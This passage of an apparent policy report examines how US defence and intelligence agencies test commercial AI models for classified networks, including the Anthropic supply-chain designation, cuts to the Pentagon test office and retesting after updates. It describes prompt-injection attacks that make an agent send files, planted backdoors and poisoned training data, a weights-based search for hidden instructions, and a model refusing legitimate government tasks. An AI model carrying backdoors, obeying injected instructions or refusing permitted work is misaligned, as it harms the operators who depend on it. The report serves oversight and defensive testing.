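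The reports would help testers mainly by improving their threat models. A red team that knew 300 people could copy a model's weights would have good reason to assume that an enemy might have them. But the $100 million threshold leaves out smaller companies, and an attacker who wanted to poison the drone's training pictures might well choose a small labelling firm. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", and Banks stressed insider threats and theft by adversaries. Neither argument shows that self-reporting would reveal what a company had missed, so the reports would supplement security tests but couldn't replace them.

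### Do common standards speed adoption or delay it?

Supporters say common standards prevent repeated work. Without them, each command that wants the document assistant may run its own assessment, ask the vendor for the same papers and reach a result that the next command doesn't trust. Congress had this in mind when it gave the team under section 1533 the purpose of enabling "rapid development or procurement", and section 6602 takes a similar approach for intelligence agencies. A vendor that knows the test in advance can also prepare for it, and a small company may be able to afford one assessment but not a separate one for each command.

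Opponents answer that AI changes faster than standards do. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. On this view, a framework due in June 2027 will describe the attacks and models of 2026, and a command that needs a tool for a war can't wait for a committee to agree on standards. Common standards can also spread a mistake, because if the common test leaves out evasion, every command is exposed instead of just one.

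Either side could be right about speed. Suppose twelve commands want the assistant. Assessing each one separately takes one team eight weeks per command. A common assessment takes one team ten weeks, and each command then needs a two-week check of its own documents and network.

| | Separate assessments | Common assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 96 team-weeks | 34 team-weeks |
| Last command finishes, with twelve teams available | Week 8 | Week 12 |
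| First commands finish, with three teams available | Week 8 | Week 12 |
| Last commands finish, with three teams available | Week 32 | Week 18 |

The common standard delays everyone by four weeks if every command has its own testers, but if testers are scarce, it delays the first three commands and saves the last three more than three months. Testers who can attack an AI system probably are scarce, and the Pentagon test office has lost much of its staff. Congress seems to share the concern, since section 1507 of the 2026 act bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests without first providing a certification to Congress. Common standards should therefore speed overall adoption of a model that many commands will use, though they may delay the command that needs it most urgently.

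That result depends on the two-week local check. A common assessment can show how often known and newly designed attacks hijack the model, but it can't cover each command's documents, permissions and analysts. If commands skip the check because the model has already "passed", they will save time by leaving out the operational part of the test. A common assessment would save less repeated work for the drone, which one service uses for one mission. A shared format for reporting the red team's access, time and results would still help, and would cause little delay.

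The order of the deadlines favours speed for now. Basumallik and colleagues note that the June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they can adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended on 3 October 2026, about eight months before the common assessment framework is due. It is unclear how the two efforts will fit together. If the agencies sign contracts in the meantime without securing access for testers, they may have to renegotiate those contracts before the framework's tests can go ahead.

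## How are commercial frontier models tested for use on classified networks?

Several organisations test a commercial frontier model before it runs on a classified network, but apparently none of them has everything needed for a full test. The developer tests its general model before release, and CAISI may test it by agreement. Cloud companies and the Defense Department then evaluate the version for government use. The best public evidence about that last stage comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department.

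Suppose the intelligence agency builds its document assistant on a commercial model. The developer has the weights, the training data and its training records, so it can search the data for signs of poisoning. But it can't write a realistic test of the assistant, because it doesn't know what the agency's documents look like or which omissions would matter. The agency can write that test because it has the captured documents, the secret files, the analysts and the network, but it can't trace a strange result back to the training data.

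The agency can't send secret documents to a company's ordinary offices, and the developer has good reason not to share its weights, because it could lose its most valuable asset if they leaked. Security clearances help a little. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This allowed the company to support classified projects, but vetting a company doesn't show how its model behaves under attack.

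### From company release to classified use

| Step | What happens | How much is public |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | The developer tests the model before release | A lot about general models, little about government versions |
| CAISI | Government testers examine the model by agreement | The arrangement and some results |
| AI Security Center of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Specialists advise on models for classified networks | Its general role, but few details of its tests |
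| Cloud host | A cloud company puts the model on approved servers and tests it | An outline, from Anthropic's court evidence |
| Defense Department evaluation | Testers try the model on prompts that imitate real work | An outline, from the same evidence |
| Local approval | An official grants an authorization to operate | The general rules, but few individual decisions |

The order of these steps is partly an inference. The court evidence describes the tests by cloud hosts and the department only for Anthropic's Claude. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI probably follow a similar route, but no public source confirms this in detail.

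Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says that the company gave its government models "the same rigorous safety testing" as its others. Those tests may not be enough, because the government version works under different conditions. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, while Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov therefore has to resist on its own any hidden instruction that a public safeguard would have stopped.

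CAISI's tests are voluntary. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Early access lets CAISI find a weakness while the developer can still fix it. But a company can limit a voluntary test, and CAISI tests a general product without the documents or permissions of the agency that will use it. It is unclear whether any agency requires a CAISI test before classified use.

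The NSA, which gathers foreign communications and helps protect classified networks, set up its AI Security Center in 2023. In an October 2024 memorandum, the president told the centre to develop fast classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. These tests measure the danger a model poses to other people's networks, not how easily the model itself could be hijacked. The centre may also test for hijacking, but no results appear to be public.

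The Defense Department separately assigns an "impact level" to the cloud systems that host models. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, and level 6 covers secret information. In June 2025 the department and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, authorized Claude for levels 4 and 5. Authorization mainly shows that the servers and their operators protect data well, not that the model resists manipulation.

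### How the department evaluates a new version

The account of the department's own tests comes from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public-sector business. He has an interest in the outcome of the lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against his account and relied on it in one of its arguments.

According to the California court's summary of Ramasamy's account, cloud providers and the department carry out security tests and independent evaluations before they approve each new Claude model for use. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, and only responds to feedback and requests. Once the model is in use, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it off. It can't patch a deployed model like ordinary software, so it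 has to train a replacement, which must then be tested as well.

This arrangement helps testers because the weights stay the same between versions, so test results don't become outdated overnight, as they can when a developer updates a public chatbot. But the system around the model can still change. If the agency gives the document assistant a new search tool, it needs to repeat the injection tests even though the weights are the same.

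Testers can detect smaller differences between two versions of a model if they give both the same prompts. Suppose the old version handles 940 of 1,000 prompts correctly and the new one handles 925. If each version got a different set of prompts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Now suppose both versions got the same prompts and differed on 45 of them, with the old version right on 30 and the new one on 15. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time.

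The testers should then read the 30 new failures. If they are scattered across many subjects, the new model may just be slightly worse. If most of them concern one country's submarines, the testers should ask the developer about its training data. The comparison would probably still miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

### New executive actions in 2026

The government moved faster after April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and restricted access to it. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* relays a Politico report that General Joshua Rudd had announced a joint task force of the two organizations he leads, the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. The task force will assess how to deploy companies' models safely on the most highly classified networks, and the AI Security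 Center will provide most of the technical expertise.

A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, which should help make the tests realistic because Cyber Command knows what its operators need. But it also means the organisation deciding whether the models are safe wants them quickly. Politico's account relies on three unnamed people, and The Decoder's summary doesn't describe how the task force will test the models.

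On 2 June the White House released an executive order creating an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" involving AI companies. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that two days later Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, said he was concerned about the "cyber weapons" companies were releasing and that they had a responsibility to be careful. A clearinghouse might help test teams if it shared weaknesses others had found, but it wouldn't replace a test of the agency's own system.

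Officials also planned in the spring for the Pentagon to review models used by government. The department reached agreements with eight companies, but it is unclear what security tests the plan or the agreements require. By August, lawmakers were criticising the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", Tucker reports.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a workforce of more than 3 million. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026. All three have cleared impact level 5, so the portal handles sensitive but not classified material. Its launch is therefore weak evidence about how the same models would be tested for a secret network.

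The department's version of ChatGPT began with chat, files, projects and customised assistants. The department plans to add more features, and each may need a new security test.

### What the Anthropic designation alleged

Officials originally expected Claude to join GenAI.mil too. The department wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, but the company refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It said its training and testing showed that Claude wasn't safe for these uses. The California court's account of that claim gives no test figures, so an outsider can't judge how strong Anthropic's evidence was.

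On 27 February 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. He made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, had given the government's reasons in a four-page memo the day before. The memo contains three technical claims, and a concern about refusals arose in the later court case.

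| Concern | What could check it | What the California court found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | An inspection of the servers and their connections | Anthropic has no such access |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic adds new data | A comparison of each new version with the old one | A deployed model doesn't change, and the department tests each replacement |
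| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | Searches for backdoors, which can't prove that there are none | The record doesn't explain how a backdoor would arise |
| Claude could refuse a legitimate task | Many trial runs on realistic tasks | Earlier refusals involved the public version, and Anthropic worked to resolve them |

The ruling mentions no test finding that supported the memo. A contractor had written a "due diligence" report on Anthropic in late February, but the court said the report contained no evidence of the alleged risks. The government's record also didn't cover the department's ability to test each model before use, or why those tests would miss drift or bias.

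The government later narrowed its case to poisoned updates, arguing that Anthropic trains every new version of Claude and could secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into one before delivering it. Testers can't rule this out, because prompts alone may not reveal a carefully planted backdoor. But the argument applies to every developer whose training the department can't inspect, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

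### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August the California court struck down one designation. It ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the relevant law covers covert sabotage by an "adversary", not an open disagreement over contract terms.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system. The majority held that Anthropic's training methods could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could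 manipulate a deployed model.

The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, so the government could win without showing that Claude had failed a test. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The department feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage.

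A commander could reasonably have that concern, but the refusals are weak evidence for it. They presumably happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version of Claude. Claude Gov exists partly because government work needs different limits. The two courts also understood the operation differently. The California court treated it as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the department he had no objection to that use.

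Refusals are much easier to test for than hidden sabotage. If testers run 3,000 realistic prompts and the model refuses none, they can be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than about 0.1% of similar prompts. An office that sends 10,000 prompts a day could still see up to about ten refusals daily, so a commander would want a second model or a person ready to take over. The test wouldn't detect a model that someone had trained to refuse only in one particular war.

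Neither court tested Claude, so the rulings are not evidence of how well it resists an attacker. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed similar rulings before. For now, the second designation remains in force for defence contracts, while a permanent injunction blocks the first, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

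### How the department assessed the replacements

Very little is public about how the department tested the models that are replacing Claude. Scientific American reports that any replacement has to pass strict security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and that staff have to remove Claude from each connected tool separately. A review of the new model would therefore need to cover those connections too, because an assistant that was safe with Claude might not be safe with a model that handles search results or stored notes differently.

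The department gave its staff 180 days from 5 March to remove Anthropic's products, and Mondaq gives 30 September as the final deadline. A fixed removal date puts pressure on testers, because an office that has lost one model may accept a weakly tested replacement rather than work without one. The clearances for ChatGPT and Grok at impact level 5 don't show whether offices accepted weakly tested replacements on classified networks. No published test compares how the government versions of these models and Claude Gov perform under attack.

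The department's own conduct also makes it hard to read the designation as a judgment about security. The California court cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos in the spring, after the designations. There is no public account of the NSA's reasons. It might have tested Mythos and found it safe enough, or decided that the model's hacking capabilities were worth the risk.

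### What outside testers can see

The evidence from the lawsuit describes testers who send prompts and study the replies, which is black-box access. A white-box test needs considerably more.

| Purpose of the test | What testers need | Do the department's testers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure performance on real work | Secret documents, analysts and the network | Yes, if the agency provides them |
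| Find out which safeguard stops an attack | Versions with each safeguard switched off | Unclear |
| Compute the most effective hidden instruction | The weights | Not shown in the court evidence |
| Look for a backdoor inside the model | The weights, and records of its internal activity | Not shown in the court evidence |
| Check for poisoned training data | The training data and its sources | Not shown in the court evidence |

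The servers that run a model on a classified network must hold a copy of its weights, but the contract may forbid government testers from examining them, or the developer may have encrypted the file. Testers can more easily examine a Chinese model such as GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, than an American model that their own agency depends on.

Outside testers sometimes get more access than ordinary customers. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without its cyber safeguards. Access of this kind doesn't by itself include the model's weights.

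A red team can search for an attack much faster if it has the model's weights. Suppose the team wants to improve a hidden instruction of 20 tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 20 × 50,000, or 1 million, ways to change one token. With the weights, the team can estimate the effect of every change in a single calculation and then try the 500 most promising. Without them, it might need 1 million queries to learn as much, and the search could take hundreds of such steps.

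Most black-box attackers avoid this problem by writing persuasive text and revising it, which was enough to beat every model in Gray Swan's competition. Testers therefore do not need white-box access to find a model's obvious weaknesses. Such access is most useful when a model has resisted every attack people have written and the agency wants better evidence before trusting it with secret files.

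The developer and the agency could probably get most of the benefit without exchanging their secrets. The developer would install its analysis tools next to the model on the classified network, and cleared staff from both sides would run them on the agency's documents. The weights and the documents would stay where they are. Training data is harder to examine, because there is too much of it to move and the developer won't want to share it. The agency could ask the developer to search the data for particular websites or authors, but the list of names might reveal which sources the agency was watching.

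## Who checks the tests, and how independent are the checkers?

Several bodies check how the United States tests military AI, but the most independent ones mostly can't stop a system from entering service. The official who can keep an AI tool off a network usually works for the organisation that wants to use it. Congress is independent and can stop almost anything, though it relies on other checkers to find out what has gone wrong.

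### What each checker can stop

| Checker | Independent of the programme manager? | Independent of the Defense Department? | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's operational test agency | Yes | No | Nothing by itself |
| Pentagon test office | Yes | Partly | A test with a poor plan, and full production of a major weapon until the office has reported |
| Official who grants authorization to operate | Usually | No | Use of the system on a government network |
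| Defense Department inspector general | Yes | Partly | Nothing by itself |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Yes | Yes | Nothing by itself |
| Congress | Yes | Yes | Spending on the system, or its use |

An operational test agency runs its service's operational tests and reports to the service's leaders. In September 2025, for example, the Air Force's agency assessed software that gives air defence crews a single picture of the sky and automated help with decisions. The Air Force had postponed the assessment by a year because the software wasn't ready, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The agency could report its findings, but the command that would use the software decided whether to accept it.

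The Pentagon test office is further from the buyer. It approves the test plans of programmes on its oversight list, and its director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon can't enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. The report doesn't have to be favourable, so the Secretary can still approve a weapon that did badly. The rule also suits missiles better than AI software, which has no production run and may change every month.

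In the year to September 2025, the office approved 28 overall test strategies and 87 individual test plans, but often attached conditions, such as testing every intended capability. It refused one strategy and one plan because the programmes lacked the resources to show that their simulations were valid.

The official who grants an authorization to operate has the most direct power over an AI tool, because staff may not run it on the network without approval. The official can approve a tool for a limited time or with conditions, but has to weigh security against the mission and usually works under the same leaders as the tool's future users.

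The Defense Department's inspector general audits whether officials followed the rules and hears complaints from whistleblowers. The Defense Secretary can halt an audit that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, but must tell Congress why. The president can dismiss an inspector general. President Trump dismissed the department's in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

GAO audits the executive branch for Congress, so the Defense Secretary can't dismiss its staff or halt its work, but he can ignore its advice. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations about weapons testing, such as involving testers earlier. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. It had acted on none by 12 August 2026, according to a letter to the Secretary published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

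An intelligence agency outside the Defense Department faces fewer of these checks. The CIA, for example, has its own inspector general and answers to the intelligence committees of Congress, but the Pentagon test office has no authority over it. If the CIA owned the document assistant, its own staff would probably do most of the checking.

### The 2025 cut to the Pentagon test office

Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which had malfunctioned in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he argued that it slowed the delivery of weapons by doing redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a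 year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Accounts of the cut range from half to three-quarters of the staff, depending on whether the figures cover all staff or only authorized civilian posts. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports a staff of 94 before the cut, including 82 civilians. Hegseth ordered a reduction to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, a cut of about half. GAO counted authorized civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, or by 76%, though only 106 of the 126 were filled.

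Some posts have since returned. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation, breaks the posts down by area. The May 2025 figures in that breakdown add up to 89 posts instead of 126, apparently because some posts are left out.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
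| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment, probably the most useful area for testing attacks on AI, had nearly all its authorized posts back by January 2026, while land warfare had 5 of its former 19. The office may still be able to judge whether a red team attacked the army's drone competently, but have few people who can judge how the attack would affect a ground battle. The number of authorized posts doesn't show how many people the office had hired or what they knew.

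GAO reports that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office had fewer staff, but it also merged some entries and removed programmes that had finished their main development. The shorter list still works out at nearly four programmes for each post the office had in January 2026, compared with about three before the staff cut.

Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in areas they didn't know well. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented faults. The office also ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the test data, and staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. Cuts to secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes, which presumably include some of the most sensitive AI.

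People who have just lost colleagues have a reason to call the cut harmful, and GAO found that the changes also streamlined some processes. But outsiders had similar worries. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cut might speed up fielding but weaken independent oversight. Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, said it put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025)).

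Hegseth may be right that some of the office's work duplicated what the services already do. The department could settle much of the argument by publishing the internal review behind his memo. According to Warren and Norcross, as of May 2026 the department had not given Congress a justification for the cut or a required analysis of its effects.

The cut also weakened the office's standing inside the Pentagon. It removed the senior civilian deputies, who had dealt with the military leaders of weapons programmes on more equal terms and had kept the office running when administrations changed. By law, the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms them, but Hegseth put Carroll Quade, a Navy test official, temporarily in charge.

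Congress responded with section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. Warren and Norcross say the department isn't meeting that requirement. In their letter, they asked 26 questions and set a deadline of 26 August, but as members of the minority party they can't compel an answer.

Fast purchasing routes create another gap in oversight. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more programmes in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that lets the services skip some of the usual steps. In February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff worry that services could choose this route to avoid operational tests. A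 service could also choose it simply to buy an AI-enabled drone sooner.

### What the office has reported about AI

The office's report for fiscal 2025, published in March 2026, is its only annual report so far to cover any period after the cut. It lists one assessment of AI and machine learning among 17 special events in the cyber assessment programme. Six of the 17 concerned the Joint Fires Network, which connects sensors with weapons.

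Much of the AI work was preparation. In October 2024, cyber assessment staff took part in an event that set AI-enabled attackers against AI-enabled defenders. They later hosted three working groups on the methods and tools that red teams need to attack AI. CDAO, DARPA and US Indo-Pacific Command wanted help assessing AI systems in fiscal 2026. The office also completed a report for a Senate committee on how to test whether AI systems survive attack, but the report doesn't appear to be public.

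The annual report calls for more people skilled in software integration and data analysis to test AI-enabled systems, and for cyber teams that know more about AI in attack and defence. The office planned to study how recent staff cuts had affected expertise across the department, though it would have been better to assess the likely effects before making the cuts.

Across all weapon types, the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The proportions were similar in the previous nine years, so they show no sign that the cut harmed testing. But the cut came eight months into the fiscal year, after testers had probably planned most of these tests, so any harm would be easier to see in the next two or three reports.

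The office found four of 11 systems operationally effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result at least that low would happen by chance about one time in five. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, the office didn't have enough data to fully judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability. The summary figures don't separate systems that use AI from those that don't.

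### The Army's security memo

The most detailed public example of an authorizing official's work comes from the Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that gives soldiers and commanders real-time data from sensors and vehicles. In July 2025 the Army awarded a $99.6 million contract for a prototype to Anduril, which makes drones and military software (Minadeo, 2025, *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*). Anduril and its partners, including Palantir and Microsoft, had 11 months to deliver, and Anduril said a prototype was working in a battlefield test after eight weeks (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

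On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology chief and the prototype's authorizing official, signed a memo that described its security in blunt terms. Stone, reporting for Reuters, quotes the line "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". Chiulli found that:

- any authorized user could reach the data without restriction;
- the system kept no log of what users did;
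- several applications from other companies had serious vulnerabilities, and the Army couldn't verify that the software was secure.

He concluded that an enemy might gain lasting access that nobody could detect, so the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk".

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, according to The Sunday Guardian. Both replies could be consistent with Chiulli's warning. He was describing the whole prototype, including other companies' applications, so Palantir's own software could have been secure even if the system wasn't. The prototype was also changing every week, so it could well have improved by the time the memo became public in October.

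Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. According to *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, an automated Particle News summary and so a weak source, Army chief information officer Leo Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to resolve. One application still needed work.

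There appears to be no public retest that shows which faults the contractors fixed. In July 2026, the Army tested a larger version in a major exercise at Fort Irwin in California, and Army leaders called the system "ready to scale" (U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026)). One participant described the exercise as a test of how fast commanders could make decisions. A fast system can still let unauthorized people in, so an owner would also want the results of a new security test.

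The faults were ordinary failures of software and access control. Nobody had deceived a model or poisoned its data, but the same faults would make any AI on the network insecure. The document assistant can't keep top secret files from an analyst with a lower clearance if the network lets every user read everything. Without logs, nobody could find out that a hidden instruction had made an agent send a file. A red team that tested only the model would have missed both the open access and the missing logs.

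This check worked even though Chiulli was an Army employee assessing an Army system. He was apparently independent enough of the contractors and the programme's managers to write a damaging memo. But work on the prototype continued, and the public accounts don't show whether he withheld approval, limited it, or accepted the risk once the fixes were under way.

The public knows about the memo only because Breaking Defense obtained a copy. Other officials may have found worse faults and approved the systems anyway, or refused approval without the public learning of it. One leaked memo isn't enough to tell which is more common.

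### How the January 2026 strategy treats testing

Hegseth's AI strategy, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, puts more pressure on officials in Chiulli's position. Under the strategy, CDAO must arrange with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this deadline is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that can't meet it may lose the contract (Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026)).

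The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board to deal with "blockers", which include authorizations to operate, testing and certification. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth said in a speech that the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks". He said a team in the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering would hold the waiver power and could take disputes to the deputy secretary (Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

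On its face, the board's waiver power covers most of the test rules. The board can't waive the law on operational tests of major weapons, but the detailed rules for AI tests are mostly department policy. For example, the board could seemingly waive Manual 5000.101's requirements for a hidden dataset and for attacks on the model. No public list shows what the board has waived, so it may have used the power on trivial paperwork, on important tests, or hardly at all.

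The under secretary's office is badly placed to judge whether a test is needed. It receives monthly figures from CDAO on how fast the strategy's main projects are deploying AI. Skipping a test would improve those figures immediately, while any resulting harm might not appear for years, and perhaps only in a war.

A board of this kind is defensible because delay can lead to deaths, some requirements duplicate others, and a formal waiver is easier to trace than an unwritten exception. GAO has criticised the department's test policies as out of date, but it wanted testers to start earlier and test repeatedly, which shortens the wait for results without reducing the evidence. The board could follow the same approach by giving each waiver an expiry date, naming the person who accepted the risk, and sending copies to the Pentagon test office.

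### When should an update trigger a new test?

The 30-day target makes retesting more important, because models may change several times a year. Retesting only new versions is not enough. In 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler after xAI changed its system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. Heidy Khlaaf cites the case in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* to argue for independent assessment, because a company can change a model's behaviour at any time.

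The tests that need repeating depend on what has changed:

| Change | What testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | The full set of attacks, a comparison with the old version, and any search for backdoors |
| New system prompt | Tests for injection, leaks and refusals |
| New tool or source of documents | Injection tests, and checks on what each user can reach |
| New filter | Attacks that adapt to the filter |
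| Compressed model or new sensor | Evasion tests on the real equipment |
| Routine software patch | Ordinary security checks, and a short set of known attacks |

A full test of every release is probably unrealistic. The Air Force's air defence software had nine releases between June 2023 and September 2025. The service's test agency observed all of them but carried out an operational assessment of only the ninth.

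Suppose a vendor releases a new model every eight weeks, and a red team needs six weeks from release day to test it. A department that meets the 30-day target will use each model for 12 days before it has the results. Each model stays in use for 56 days, so the department would be running a model without finished tests about 21% of the time. It could avoid this by getting the model before its public release, as CAISI sometimes does, or by allowing only low-risk uses until the red team finishes.

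Automated tests can give a quick warning during those 12 days. Suppose known attacks succeeded against the old version of the document assistant 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in the new version, testers would need about 760 runs of each version. Software could finish these runs in a day or two, but they would cover only attacks that are already known.

Small changes can also add up undetected. If each of ten updates raised the attack success rate by half a percentage point, the rate would climb from 1% to 6%, but comparing each version with the previous one, using 760 runs per version, would usually miss every increase. Testers should therefore compare each version with the last one that had a full test. This is easy if the agency keeps a copy of the old model, but impossible if it reaches the model through a vendor's service and the vendor has withdrawn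 that version.

### How often do required AI tests take place?

No published figure seems to show how often the department completes and documents the AI tests its rules require. GAO examined test policies in its December 2025 audit and the Pentagon test office's staff and workload in its June 2026 audit. Neither audit measured how many AI systems had undergone their required tests.

Neither of the two closest figures can be used as a completion rate. The first, 16 adequate evaluations out of 26, covers weapons of every kind, but only those on the oversight list that the office evaluated that year. The second, 15 rapid programmes out of 110, counts only the programmes the office oversees, and a service's own agency may have tested the others properly.

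To calculate one, an auditor would need a list of the department's AI systems, a record of which tests each system required, and the test reports. The list may be the hardest part, because offices can disagree about what counts as an AI system, and staff may use tools that nobody approved. Waivers also complicate the count, because a system can be untested and still comply with the rules if the board waived its test.

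The audit could still be fairly small. If an auditor drew 60 systems at random and found complete records for 45, the estimated share of systems with complete records would be 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Congress could then see whether missing tests were rare or common. The auditor should also read some of the reports to see how thorough the tests were. The assessments of major AI systems that Congress wants by January 2028 might supply some of the data, though they will leave out systems with few users.

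### How much should testers publish?

On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's test office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. The Pentagon said that modern analysis tools could combine scattered public facts to find weaknesses in weapons, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. An official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports were now on a site restricted to authorized users.

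The concern that test reports could help an enemy has some basis. If one report says that an aircraft can't detect a certain missile, and another says the new sensor is two years late, an enemy can work out how long the weakness will last. AI makes it easier to search thousands of pages for such pairs.

But removing the links did little to keep the files from an enemy. On 17 August they were still on the same website for anyone who knew the addresses, and POGO, a group that monitors government, has collected copies. Foreign intelligence services presumably saved copies years ago. POGO argues that the removal breaks the law, because one statute requires an unclassified annual report and another requires the department to post reports to Congress online. Future reports matter more, because nobody has copies of them yet and they would show how the staff cut has affected testing.

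Publishing everything would be a mistake too. The test office already puts many of its findings in classified reports, and it has an extra reason to do so with AI. The Army could safely describe the faults in its NGC2 prototype once the contractors had fixed them. But a paint pattern that deceives the drone may keep working for years because no general fix exists, so delaying publication by a few months wouldn't make publishing it safe.

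| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to an outside checker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the required tests took place | Very low | High |
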